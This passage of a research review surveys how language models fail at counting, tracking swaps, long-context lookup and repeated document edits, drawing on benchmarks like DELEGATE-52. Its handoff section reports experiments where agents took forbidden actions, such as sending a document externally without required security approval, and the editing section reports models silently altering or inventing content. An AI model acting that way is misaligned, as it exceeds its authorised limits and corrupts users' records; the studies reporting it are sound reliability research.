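The model still has to stop after the right number of items in this test, so Dai and Fan go too far in describing it as free of counting. They acknowledge that the test can't distinguish misreading the list from losing one's place in it or stopping at the wrong point. The overruns and omissions also match what Guo and colleagues found for strings of a single letter.

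Claude's results don't fit the proposed explanation very well. If it can copy 448 identical items, it could perhaps number them as it copies and so count far beyond 89. The lack of landmarks in the list doesn't explain why it fails to do this. One possible reason is that the prompt specifies a single integer as the answer and includes no method. Dai and Fan report finding no prompt that raised a model's capacity, but they tried only a few changes, such as putting irrelevant text before the task and switching reasoning on or off. Their null result applies to the reasoning that models produce when they aren't given a method, and telling a model to number the items as it copies them might work better.

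### Tracking objects through swaps

Swaps, unlike identical items, leave a record that a model can reread. In Dai and Fan's tracking task, four coloured objects start in four places. The model reads a list of swaps, one per line, and has to say where one of the objects ends up. Guessing gives the right answer a quarter of the time. Dai and Fan tested 33 models, 13 of them with reasoning both on and off.

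Reasoning raised the number of swaps a model could track in 12 of those 13, by a median factor of 4.6. It raised their counting capacity by a median factor of only 1.07. The table gives five examples.

| Model | Items counted, reasoning off | Items counted, reasoning on | Swaps tracked, reasoning off | Swaps tracked, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 580 | 620 | 131 | At least 328 |
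| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 364 | 364 | 46 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 | 4 | About 300 (8 to 950) |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 | 4 | At least 700 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | At least 70 | None | About 31 |

The factor of 4.6 is a rough middle of a very wide range. The Claude models, which already tracked dozens of swaps without reasoning, improved by a factor of about three at most, while the three OpenAI models improved by factors of 40 or more. Many runs with reasoning hit the output limit or had no settled boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only model with a firm boundary both with and without reasoning, didn't improve at all.

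The known limit on composing swaps in one pass doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 failed after about four swaps, because a fixed number of layers is enough for four objects. The models failed at updating the positions, not at reading the list. At and beyond their boundaries, they still reported the last swap correctly 89% of the time. They also answered 96% of location questions correctly when the prompt gave the final positions.

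An experiment on Gemma 4 26B's internal states more directly supports the idea that reasoning works by rereading. Dai and Fan ran the model on a history of two swaps but replaced its internal states at the second swap with states from a history with a different first swap. Without reasoning, 28% to 59% of its answers about the affected objects matched the other history, compared with 13% to 39% when they put the model's own states back. They then switched reasoning on for 40 cases in which the replacement had changed the answer. The model went through the written swaps again and was right in 38 of the 39 complete replies.

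Results on other tracking tests are mixed. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) says that earlier results on a test with boxes whose contents change show a real but limited ability. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that even very small models do better than people in naturalistic stories. A bare list of swaps may therefore underestimate how well a model follows events in ordinary prose.

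### Counting capacity and long tasks

Dai and Fan suspect that counting draws on a more general ability to keep track of a long task. Their main evidence is a comparison with time horizons estimated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Across 24 models, counting capacity and time horizon had a rank correlation of 0.83. Both tend to be higher in models that are better at everything, so Dai and Fan controlled for general capability using an index of more than 50 benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI. The partial correlation was 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.87.

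They found this link by screening 66 benchmarks, enough for a few strong correlations to turn up by chance, but it survives a standard correction for multiple comparisons. It's much less clear that counting capacity improves predictions. When they predicted horizons for models from vendors left out of the fit, adding counting capacity to the index raised the share of variance explained from 81% to 90%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 30.

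Some models fit the pattern badly. Claude Opus 4 had the highest counting capacity, 627, and a time horizon of 100 minutes. Opus 4.6 had nearly the same capacity and a horizon of 719 minutes. The later Opus models had much lower capacities and would be a good test of the link, but METR's list didn't include them.

Dai and Fan also had two models count while doing a second task. Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity fell by a third in all five repetitions when it also had to follow a chain of links. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost about a fifth of its capacity when it also had to apply a rule to a grid, but this loss was not clearly larger than its loss with an undemanding text of similar length. Another apparent effect, seen in single runs of both models, disappeared on repetition. Dai and Fan do not claim that counting is necessary or sufficient for agent work, and this evidence does not support choosing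 an agent by its counting capacity.

### Counting records that differ

Each of the expense agent's 300 receipts has its own reference, date and supplier, so the agent can list them and find its place again.

Current models make few errors when counting short lists of distinct items. *The Position Curse* (2026) found that Qwen3.5 models with nine billion parameters or more counted lists of up to 20 items almost without error. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, tested seven older models on lists of 3 to 15 words and found more errors. Qwen 2.5 32B counted lists of ten common words correctly every time, but it was right on only 5% of lists of 11, usually answering 12. All seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, although the strings took about four times as many tokens at the longest length. This may be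 because distinctive items are easier to keep apart.

The experiment closest to counting receipts is in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* by Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026). They scattered up to 20 short records, each with a city and a score, through essays of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked 12 groups of open-weight models to count the records. Without reasoning, median accuracy on the shortest texts was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and zero with 20. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. When reasoning, the models listed the records one by one, and just before each entry their attention went mainly to the next record in the text.

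Listing works less well in longer texts, because the model can miss a record. With reasoning, Ministral 3 8B counted five records correctly 97% of the time in texts of 1,000 tokens and 70% of the time in texts of 20,000. If it misses each record independently, 70% for five records means a 7% chance of missing each one, and it would count 20 records correctly about 24% of the time. Shan and colleagues didn't test frontier models or close to 300 records. But even a model that misses only one receipt in a thousand would get the total for 300 receipts wrong about a quarter of the time.

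An agent can also make an easy count hard by discarding what distinguishes the records. Suppose it has to count approved receipts, and its tool returns only the status column, "approved, approved, approved" and so on for 300 rows. This task is almost the same as Dai and Fan's test, and a few rejected receipts among the approved ones would probably make it harder. If the tool returns each receipt's reference next to its status, the agent can at least write down its place in the list.

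## Measurements on current models: finding facts in long inputs

An agent that lists receipts before counting them has to find each one in the text. The difficulty depends on the length of the text and on what else in it resembles a receipt. The table divides lookup tasks into six structures and gives an example of each.

| Structure | In the input | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| One unique key | "Halden: 4.10", and no other entry for Halden | What is Halden's rate? 4.10 |
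| First of several matches | "Halden: 4.10 … Halden: 4.25 … Halden: 4.40" | What was Halden's first rate? 4.10 |
| Latest of several matches | The same three entries | What is Halden's rate now? 4.40 |
| Match by meaning | "Stuart has been vegan for years" | Who can't eat brandade, a salt-cod dish? Stuart |
| Several hops | "Orme owns Halden … Orme banks in Bergen" | Where does Halden's owner bank? Bergen |
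| Aggregation | 300 receipts, each marked approved or rejected | Are most of them approved? Yes |

### One unique key

The classic test of long inputs, needle in a haystack, plants one sentence in a long irrelevant text and asks the model to retrieve it. RULER, a 2024 benchmark, added multi-hop tracing, aggregation and question answering, according to *Needle In A Multimodal Haystack* (2024). The plain needle test no longer distinguishes between models. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Brazilian model, reports that most current models score above 98%, and the software vendor CodingFleet reports scores of 96% for GPT-5.5 and 99% for Gemini 3 at a million tokens.

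These scores are weak evidence about other kinds of lookup. Chroma, which makes search databases, tested 18 models in 2025 and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. Researchers have therefore moved to harder tests, mainly MRCR, NoLiMa, GraphWalks and Oolong, which are described below. Scores are often hard to compare because several versions of the needle test and of MRCR are in use, as Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) points out. Some developers have also stopped reporting scores on these tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists only the programming benchmark ProgramBench under long context.

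### One of eight similar answers

In multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR), a user repeatedly makes similar requests in a long conversation, such as asking for a poem about the same animal. The model must then reproduce one particular reply, for example the third poem. The hardest common version has eight matching requests.

In March 2026, the blog post *Long Context Benchmarks* listed scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and a million. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 96.3% in that range, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, it scored 100%, compared with 91.5% for Sol. Newer models don't always score higher, though. CodingFleet puts Opus 4.7 at 32.2%, less than half of Opus 4.6's score.

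The software developer Simon Willison thought that OpenAI might have overcome one of the lasting problems of long inputs (Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*). That seems right for this structure. But the structure already has a short C-RASP program, which can recognize the third match by checking that exactly two came before. And when there are always eight matches, the latest is the eighth. So the result doesn't show that a model can find a supplier's latest rate without being told how many rates there are.

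### First value and latest value

*Unable to Forget* (2025) introduced a more direct test of latest-value lookup. The model reads a stream of updates to up to 46 keys, then must give the last value of each key. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, extended this by asking for either the first or the latest value after identical inputs. Their keys were categories such as "visual art", and each received between 3 and 300 values, such as "impressionism" then "baroque".

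With three values per key, the 39 models averaged about 94% on both the first-value and latest-value questions. First-value accuracy was still 96% with 50 values, then fell to 73% with 100. With 300 values, accuracy was 25% for first values and 3% for latest values. All 39 models did better overall on first values. C-RASP predicts this order because first-occurrence lookup can be written as a C-RASP program and latest-occurrence lookup can't.

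The size of the gap is less certain because some inputs probably didn't fit in the models' context windows. At the highest level, the input contains $46 \times 300 = 13{,}800$ pairs, which takes tens of thousands of tokens, and the smallest window was 8,000 tokens.

The results for reasoning models also look odd. Chattaraj and Raj summarize each model's accuracy across all levels as a single score, with a maximum of about 188. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 on first values but 22.0 on latest values, and o4-mini also scored 22.0 on latest values. A model would get 22.0 if it answered everything correctly with three values per key and nothing correctly with ten or more. A model that can find the first of 300 values can probably find the latest of ten, so empty replies or misread instructions seem more likely to explain the low scores, particularly as 42.5% of all latest-value errors were missing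 answers. Chattaraj and Raj's advice against using reasoning models to track changing information therefore rests on weak evidence.

Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly an exception, scoring 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on latest values. If its accuracy fell mostly at the highest levels, as the first-value averages did, it probably did well at latest-value lookup with up to about 100 values per key. The models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so today's best models may do better.

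### Why earlier values get in the way

When models got a key's latest value wrong, 56% of the wrong answers were earlier values of the same key, and only 0.2% were made up. Over 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of doubt. In the expense job, returning an earlier value would mean giving an old rate for the right supplier, which would look plausible.

One proposed mechanism is that attention spreads over many similar keys. Since attention weights add up to one, each extra match takes weight away from the right one. Suppose a supplier has $N$ rates in the file. The model can recognize the first rate as it reads, and can later give it a score that is higher than all the others by $\Delta$. It can't recognize the latest rate in this way, but it can give later entries gradually higher scores. If these rise evenly by a total of $\Delta$ from the first entry to the last, the weights on the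 right entry are

$$w_{\text{first}} = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+N-1}, \qquad w_{\text{latest}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} e^{-i\Delta/(N-1)}}.$$

With $\Delta = 4$ and three entries, a lookup for the first entry gives it 96% of the weight, and a lookup for the latest gives it 87%. With 50 entries the figures are 53% and 8%, and with 300 they are 15% and 1%. This is a toy calculation about a single attention operation, and a low weight doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer. But it shows why both lookups could get worse as matches accumulate, and why the lookup for the latest value would get worse first.

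Chattaraj and Raj favour a different mechanism, a pull towards the beginning of the input. Every later token can attend to an early one, so early tokens may gain extra influence. Their data give this only limited support. On a scale from 0 for a key's first value to 1 for its last, the wrong answers to latest-value questions averaged 0.12 when each key had three values. Only the first value (0) and the second (0.5) can be wrong in that case, so a model with no preference would average 0.25, and the lower average shows some pull towards the first value. With more values per key, the average moved towards the middle of the scale, as expected if all the earlier values were about equally likely to be chosen. Chattaraj and Raj did not look at the models' attention, so both mechanisms remain guesses.

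If the updates are evenly shuffled, the latest values of all 46 keys typically lie within the last 200 or so of the 13,800 pairs, so distance can't be the main problem. An older finding, that models use facts in the middle of an input less well than facts at either end, doesn't explain the failures either, because the latest values are near the end. An agent with a file tool could read only the end of the log.

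Average accuracy also hides a split between sessions. With 200 or more values per key, a model usually gave the latest value for either more than 85% of the keys in a session or fewer than 5%. Each session tested all the keys at once, so if lookups failed independently, session accuracies would cluster around the average. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention commits to either early or recent entries. The same pattern would appear if the model used one method for its whole reply and sometimes chose the wrong one.

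### Partial matches

Newer models also have trouble when many items partly match the target. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models about 128,000 tokens of random words and asked for every sequence of five words in which each word met its own condition, such as containing certain letters. Each list had exactly one such sequence. With high reasoning effort, Opus 4.6 found it 99% of the time, GPT-5.4 93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59%. When the researchers altered the lists, without lengthening them, so that a quarter of the words met one of the five conditions, accuracy fell to 7%, 5% and 1%, respectively.

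The models could write at most 16,000 tokens, including their reasoning, and reaching that limit was the main cause of failure. So the drop partly reflects the extra searching that partial matches require, and the models might have finished with a higher limit.

Opus 4.6 found a run of five words in alphabetical order in 97% of the random lists, but in only 1% after the researchers scattered eight near-misses through each list, each with one pair of words swapped. When the near-misses were close to the target, it found the target 98% of the time. The drop to 1% is hard to interpret, because a random list of 26,000 words should already contain roughly 400 such near-misses by chance, so eight more ought to make little difference. Perhaps the planted runs stand out in some way that normally helps the model find the target. In lists made from real documents, the scattered near-misses lowered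 Opus 4.6's accuracy only from 61% to 49% and didn't change GPT-5.4's.

### Matches without shared words

NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", removes the words that a question and its answer would normally share. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the fact in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and the question is who has been to Dresden. The theories discussed so far treat keys as given symbols, so they don't predict how hard such questions are.

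*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) ran a version of NoLiMa on book text of up to a million characters, or somewhere over 200,000 tokens. One of the easier questions was who can't eat fish-based meals, when the text said only that Stuart was vegan. A harder one named a dish, brandade, so the model also had to know that brandade contains fish. At the full length, GPT-5 correctly answered all 16 easier questions and 15 of the 16 harder ones. Gemini 3 Flash got 16 and 13, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, got 8 and 4.

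These samples are small, and 15 out of 16 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 70% to almost 100%. Still, the better models clearly don't depend on shared words at this length. Across models and lengths, the success rate on the harder questions was an average of 27 percentage points higher with a prompt that asked for brief reasoning than with one that asked for line citations.

### Several hops

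Another of Banerjee and colleagues' tests required combining two planted facts, such as who founded a company and what that person specialized in. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly at least 98% of the time at every input length up to a million characters. The surrounding facts were unrelated to the question, which made the two relevant ones easy to pick out.

GraphWalks is a harder test, in which the model reads a long list of links between points in a network. For "parents" questions, it must list every point that links directly to a given one. For breadth-first search questions, it must list the points that lie a certain number of links away. Answers are scored by F1, which penalizes both missing and wrong points. According to Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on parents questions at a million tokens. On breadth-first search,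 it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. The older Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1 on breadth-first search at those lengths.

This order fits the theory. Parents questions take one step, while breadth-first search requires carrying a set of points from each step to the next, much like reachability, which is hard in a single pass. But 91.1 at 256,000 tokens is a good result for a structure that is hard in theory.

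Agents often search a long input for relevant passages instead of reading all of it, which works badly when the answer depends on several facts. Banerjee and colleagues split 609 news articles into 6,296 passages and retrieved the ten most similar to each question. These included at least one of the required facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. A later fact in the chain may have little in common with the question's wording, so a similarity search can easily miss it. An agent can search again after finding the first fact, but this test didn't allow for that.

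### Questions about the whole input

Oolong tests aggregation, in which almost any record can affect the answer. Its synthetic part requires counts, comparisons and distributions over many short records (*TrajLong*, 2026). Its other part has 6,072 questions about transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show (*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition*, 2026). *Oolong* (2025) reports that the leading models of the time did poorly on both. Even strong models had trouble planning how much reasoning to use on each record before reaching their limit.

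Jain and Velingker provide newer figures for a related task. They compared asking a model for a run of five alphabetically ordered words in a list with asking for the longest ordered run. The longest run also had five words, but the model had to rule out anything longer. Opus 4.6's score fell from 97% to 23%, GPT-5.4's from 62% to 12%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 43% to 2%.

The researchers also tested whether letting the model reason for longer solves the problem. With up to 128,000 output tokens, GPT-5.4 found the run of five in 92% of lists instead of 62%. But when they used shorter words, so that the same 128,000 input tokens held 60,000 words instead of 26,000, its accuracy dropped to 10%. For a search like this, the number of records predicts difficulty better than the number of tokens.

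### Predicted and observed difficulty

| Structure | C-RASP program? | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| One unique key | Yes | 96% to 99% at a million tokens |
| A given one of eight matches | Yes | 96.3% at 512,000 to a million tokens |
| First of many matches | Yes | 96% with 50 values per key, 25% with 300 |
| Latest of many matches | No | About 94% with three values per key, 3% with 300 |
| Match by meaning | No prediction | 15 of 16 at a million characters |
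| Two hops between unique facts | Yes | At least 98% at a million characters |
| Any number of hops | Only if TC0 = NC1 | 91.1 at 256,000 tokens, 79.4 at a million, for a limited number of hops |
| Majority over the whole input | Yes | Poor on Oolong's wider mix of questions in 2025 |

The first-value and latest-value rows are averages over 39 models from 2025 or earlier, while most other rows show one of the best models, so only large differences between rows mean much.

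C-RASP correctly predicts the relative difficulty of looking up first and latest values, whereas BAPO with scored attention rates latest-value lookup as easy. BAPO is more accurate for aggregation. It rates majority as hard, and models have done poorly on both majority questions and Oolong, even though majority has a C-RASP program. A forecaster who uses only one of these theories will therefore miss a task structure that models handle poorly.

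Neither theory explains why models get worse at first-value lookup between 50 and 300 values, though the spreading of attention might. The theories also don't explain why the eight-match test wasn't solved until September 2026. Veitsman and colleagues saw older models fail at first-occurrence lookup. Those failures don't recur in Chattaraj and Raj's test, possibly because a question about the first "visual art" is easier to understand than a pattern of single letters.

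For step 3 of the expense job, the number of earlier rates for the same supplier probably predicts reliability better than the length of the file does. A 200-page file with one rate per supplier resembles the needle test, while a two-page file with 40 rates for one supplier is closer to the test that models failed.

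## Simulated delegated workflows

In step 5 of the expense job, the model splits a ledger by category and writes a new version of the file, which counting and lookup tests don't require. Any line it drops is missing from every later version. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how such damage builds up over 20 edits. By the end, the best three of the 19 models tested had lost about 25% of the document's content on average.

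### Edits that should cancel out

The DELEGATE-52 benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and weaving patterns. Each environment contains real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually five to ten editing tasks, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the tasks don't need.

Every task is a pair of instructions, one of which undoes the other. For example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into one file per expense category, then merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the ledger it started from, so nobody has to write out the correct intermediate files. Laban and colleagues chained ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 edits, and started a new session for each edit.

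Each field has its own scoring program, which breaks the original and final versions into parts and compares them. For a recipe, the ingredients and steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. The program treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as the same amount, but not 200 g and 800 g.

The method can't show which of the two edits in a round trip caused the damage. It also rewards half-finished work, since a partial edit is easier to undo. GPT-5.4 judged a sample of 12,409 edits and found that the models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 94% of them, but only part in 17%. The scores may therefore be a little too high.

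### Scores after two edits and after twenty

The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models. A critical error is a loss of at least 10 points in a single round trip.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical error | Share of loss from critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% | 86% |
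| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% | 96% |

Across all 19 models, the average loss was about half. Python code was the main exception, with 17 models scoring at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. These figures will soon be out of date. The test used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and its newest OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, is from March 2026.

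The 19 models ranked almost the same after two edits as after 20, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of scores. A two-edit test would therefore have been a quick and fairly good way to choose a model. Laban and colleagues conclude that short tests don't reliably predict long-run performance, and they are right about how much of a document will survive. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits and 16 points apart after 20.

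Compounding the loss from the first round trip doesn't predict the later scores either. If GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of the document in every round trip, it would have 56% left after ten, but it scored 71.5. For Kimi K2.5, the same calculation gives 39%, but the actual score was 64.1.

### Few errors, large losses

Most of the damage comes from occasional large losses. Critical errors account for 81% to 97% of the loss, depending on the model, yet most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had none. Dividing the average loss from critical errors by the share of runs that had one gives roughly 50 points per affected run for each of the top three models. So when the average loss is 25%, a particular ledger is more likely to stay nearly intact or lose about half its content than to lose a quarter of it.

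The risk of a critical error also falls as a run goes on. GPT-5.4 made one in the first round trip in 13.9% of runs. At that rate, 78% of runs would have had at least one by the tenth round trip, but 55% did. As in the dispute over whole tasks, a mix of fragile and sturdy documents could explain this, because the fragile ones would fail early. Most environments also have fewer than ten tasks, so later round trips repeat earlier edits.

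Some of the severity may come from the scoring, because a missing bracket that a person could fix in seconds might stop a scoring program from reading half the file. Laban and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the programs tolerate common formatting errors and by inspecting very low scores while building the benchmark.

Better models made errors that were harder to notice. Deleted content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, the two weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude 4.6 models. The Claude models mostly altered or invented content, and comparing the number of entries before and after an edit would miss most of those errors. Asking another model to compare the versions doesn't work very well either. When the two versions had similar lengths, GPT-5.4's similarity ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the benchmark's scores.

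### Document size, distractors and variety

To test the effect of size, Laban and colleagues cut five long documents (a ledger, a calendar, a playlist, satellite records and a spreadsheet) to several lengths and gave them to GPT-5.4. After 20 edits, the 1,000-token versions scored 91.4 and the 10,000-token versions 59.9. The share lost rose from 9% to 40%, so each line was more likely to be damaged in a long file than in a short one. After two edits the pattern was barely visible, and the 6,000-token versions scored highest.

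The irrelevant files did harm too. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20.

Task variety made the biggest difference. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 repeated the same pair of edits ten times and finished with a score of 87.1, compared with 66.9 when the tasks varied. Three other GPT models showed gaps of 18 to 23 points. A forecast based only on the number of edits would miss this effect, because a new kind of edit can cause new kinds of damage. Repeating tasks still did harm. In runs extended to 100 edits by cycling through the same tasks, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7, though more slowly than at the start.

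### Which edits did more damage

The benchmark also allows a direct but rough test of whether task structure predicts reliability. A language model labelled each task with the operations it requires, from a list of 11, and Laban and colleagues correlated the labels with GPT-5.2's scores on 14,973 single round trips. Six of the 11 labels had a statistically significant correlation with the scores.

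| Operation | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Split and merge | −0.080 |
| Classification | −0.076 |
| Format knowledge | −0.060 |
| Context expansion | +0.023 |
| Referencing | +0.043 |
| String manipulation | +0.068 |

The direction matches what one would predict from the structure of the tasks. To split a ledger, the model has to put every line in exactly one file, and nothing in the output shows that it skipped a line. Changing a date format is string manipulation, which the model can do line by line. But sorting also rearranges the whole document, and it isn't among the significantly harder operations. And format knowledge isn't a structural feature, because it concerns what the model has learned about a file type.

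The correlations are tiny. A correlation of −0.08 explains less than 1% of the variation in scores. But because most of the damage comes from rare collapses, even a weak correlation can reflect a noticeable difference in risk. GPT-5.2 made a critical error in 15.8% of first round trips. Suppose that half the tasks involved splitting and merging and that the whole correlation came from critical errors. About 19% of those tasks would then have a critical error, compared with 13% of the others. That difference might justify checking the split-and-merge tasks first, but it wouldn't show which of them had failed.

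Tasks that combined operations were also harder. The average score fell from 94.0 for tasks with one operation to 82.6 for tasks with five, although only 5% of tasks had four or more. These results all come from one model, and the 14,973 round trips are far from independent because they cover only about 2,100 different tasks. Laban and colleagues call the results preliminary.

### Why repetitive documents did better

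GPT-5.2 did less damage to repetitive documents than to less repetitive ones, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = +0.26). This appears to contradict the finding that repetition makes exact copying harder. Nobody has tested why the two results differ, so the following explanations are inferences.

The most likely explanation is that the documents weren't very repetitive. Laban and colleagues measured the share of 5-grams (sequences of five words) that occur more than once. It averaged 7% in science and engineering, the most repetitive category, and 3% in everyday documents. In the sensor readings that models failed to copy, almost every stretch recurred. Even at 7%, a document has plenty of unique text to help a model keep its place.

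The kind of repetition probably matters too. A ledger may repeat an account name on every line, but the date, payee and amount change, which helps a model tell the lines apart.

DELEGATE-52 also scores errors more leniently than the copying tests, where one wrong symbol made the whole copy wrong. Missing or extra repeats, the typical copying error, would barely lower a DELEGATE-52 score. Losing one of 40 identical lines, for example, might reduce it by two or three points, and some of the scoring programs ignore the order of entries.

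Familiarity could produce the same result even if repetition doesn't help. The repetitive documents include chess games and descriptions of molecules, whose strict formats models may know well from training. Models did worse on documents that read like ordinary prose, by almost exactly the same amount (d of −0.26), so the two measures may largely divide the documents in the same way.

An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping a ledger's format and length fixed, varying how many neighbouring lines are identical, and scoring the output with both an exact and a tolerant measure. Until that is done, the DELEGATE-52 result is not a reason to trust a model with a column of 300 mostly identical amounts.

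### When the model had tools

In the main experiment, the models received the files as text and wrote out the new versions. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python code. All four did worse with the tools. GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3 and GPT-4.1's from 49.5 to 40.4, even though the models could now ignore the irrelevant files and opened only 7% to 22% of them.

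The models often rewrote files even when they had tools that could avoid it. GPT-4.1 used code alone for 10% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%. For the rest, they mostly wrote out whole files, as before. In the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, Simon Willison objected that reading a file and writing it back is the same risky procedure with an extra step. Modern coding agents have commands that replace or insert short pieces of text without changing the rest of the file.

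The objection is strong for local edits but weaker for the tasks that proved hardest. Splitting a ledger into several files moves nearly every line, so a replace command doesn't help much. A script could move the lines, but the model would still have to decide which category each one belongs to. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and warns against treating its simple harness as representative of commercial systems. The researchers expect checks and specialized tools to reduce the damage, but they don't measure by how much.

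### When a model sees its own mistakes

Each edit in DELEGATE-52 starts a new session, so earlier errors can affect later edits only through the document. An agent working in a single long session also sees its own previous answers. Sinha and colleagues studied how those answers affect later ones.

The running-sum task is designed to test only execution. The dictionary in the prompt contains all the knowledge required, and the list of words is the plan, so the model only has to look up each word's number and add it to the total. Qwen3 32B did this almost perfectly on the first turn, but with one word per turn and no written reasoning, fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes after 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although even small models could do a single step.

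When each turn contains several words, the test measures how many additions a model can do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. None of the models managed more than six without written reasoning. When they reasoned in writing, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 and Grok 4 managed 384, both far fewer than GPT-5.

To find out why accuracy falls over many turns, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in a model's history and found that these lowered its later accuracy. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount, even to a wrong total, so an error carried forward in the total didn't count as a new one. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the conversation wasn't what lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues call the effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because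 a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes.

The Qwen3 reasoning models did not show the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals didn't remove it either, and it used up more of the context window and introduced new arithmetic errors. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, but this only suits tasks where the older turns no longer matter.

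Some evidence suggests that self-conditioning also occurs outside this artificial task. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed agent runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores. However, they counted runs in which an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake, and this may have other causes. For example, an agent may repeat a search because it fails to find a better alternative.

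### Conditions that weaken in a handoff

When several agents share a job, one often works from a summary written by another. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens in these handoffs to a condition that should block an action. In one of their scenarios, a reviewer notes that nobody may send a document outside the company until the security team approves it. In the handoff, the approval becomes a formality that can follow later, and the next agent sends the document.

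The reviewer identified the condition correctly in all 1,296 runs. What varied was how the handoff presented it.

| Handoff | Condition weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Condition stated in full | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened, with the structure kept | 27.8% | 0% |
| Shortened over several handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Approval left for a later agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |

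These percentages don't show how often agents' handoffs go wrong in practice, because the experiment deliberately created the pressures that weaken a condition. The researchers also told the receiving agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it, which made forbidden actions more likely. Models also differed a lot. GPT-5.4 mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning did in 58% of runs.

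In the repair experiments, agents chose the forbidden action in 81% of runs when nothing was repaired. Adding back the missing requirement alone lowered this only to 73%, but adding a label that marked it as a reason to stop lowered it to zero. So the agents mainly needed to know that the condition was binding. In the expense job, "don't pay invoice 212 until the warehouse confirms delivery" might become "delivery confirmation pending", which still mentions the delivery but no longer forbids the payment.

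In another test, Sun and colleagues told the receiving agent to check for authorization before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85% to 2%, but the handoff was as misleading as before, so another agent that relied on it without the same instruction could still take forbidden actions.

### Damage outside the requested edit

*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) tests whether agents can change one part of an office file without disturbing the rest. Its benchmark, OfficeEditBench, has 170 tasks involving spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. An agent passes a task only if it makes every required change and leaves all protected content unchanged.

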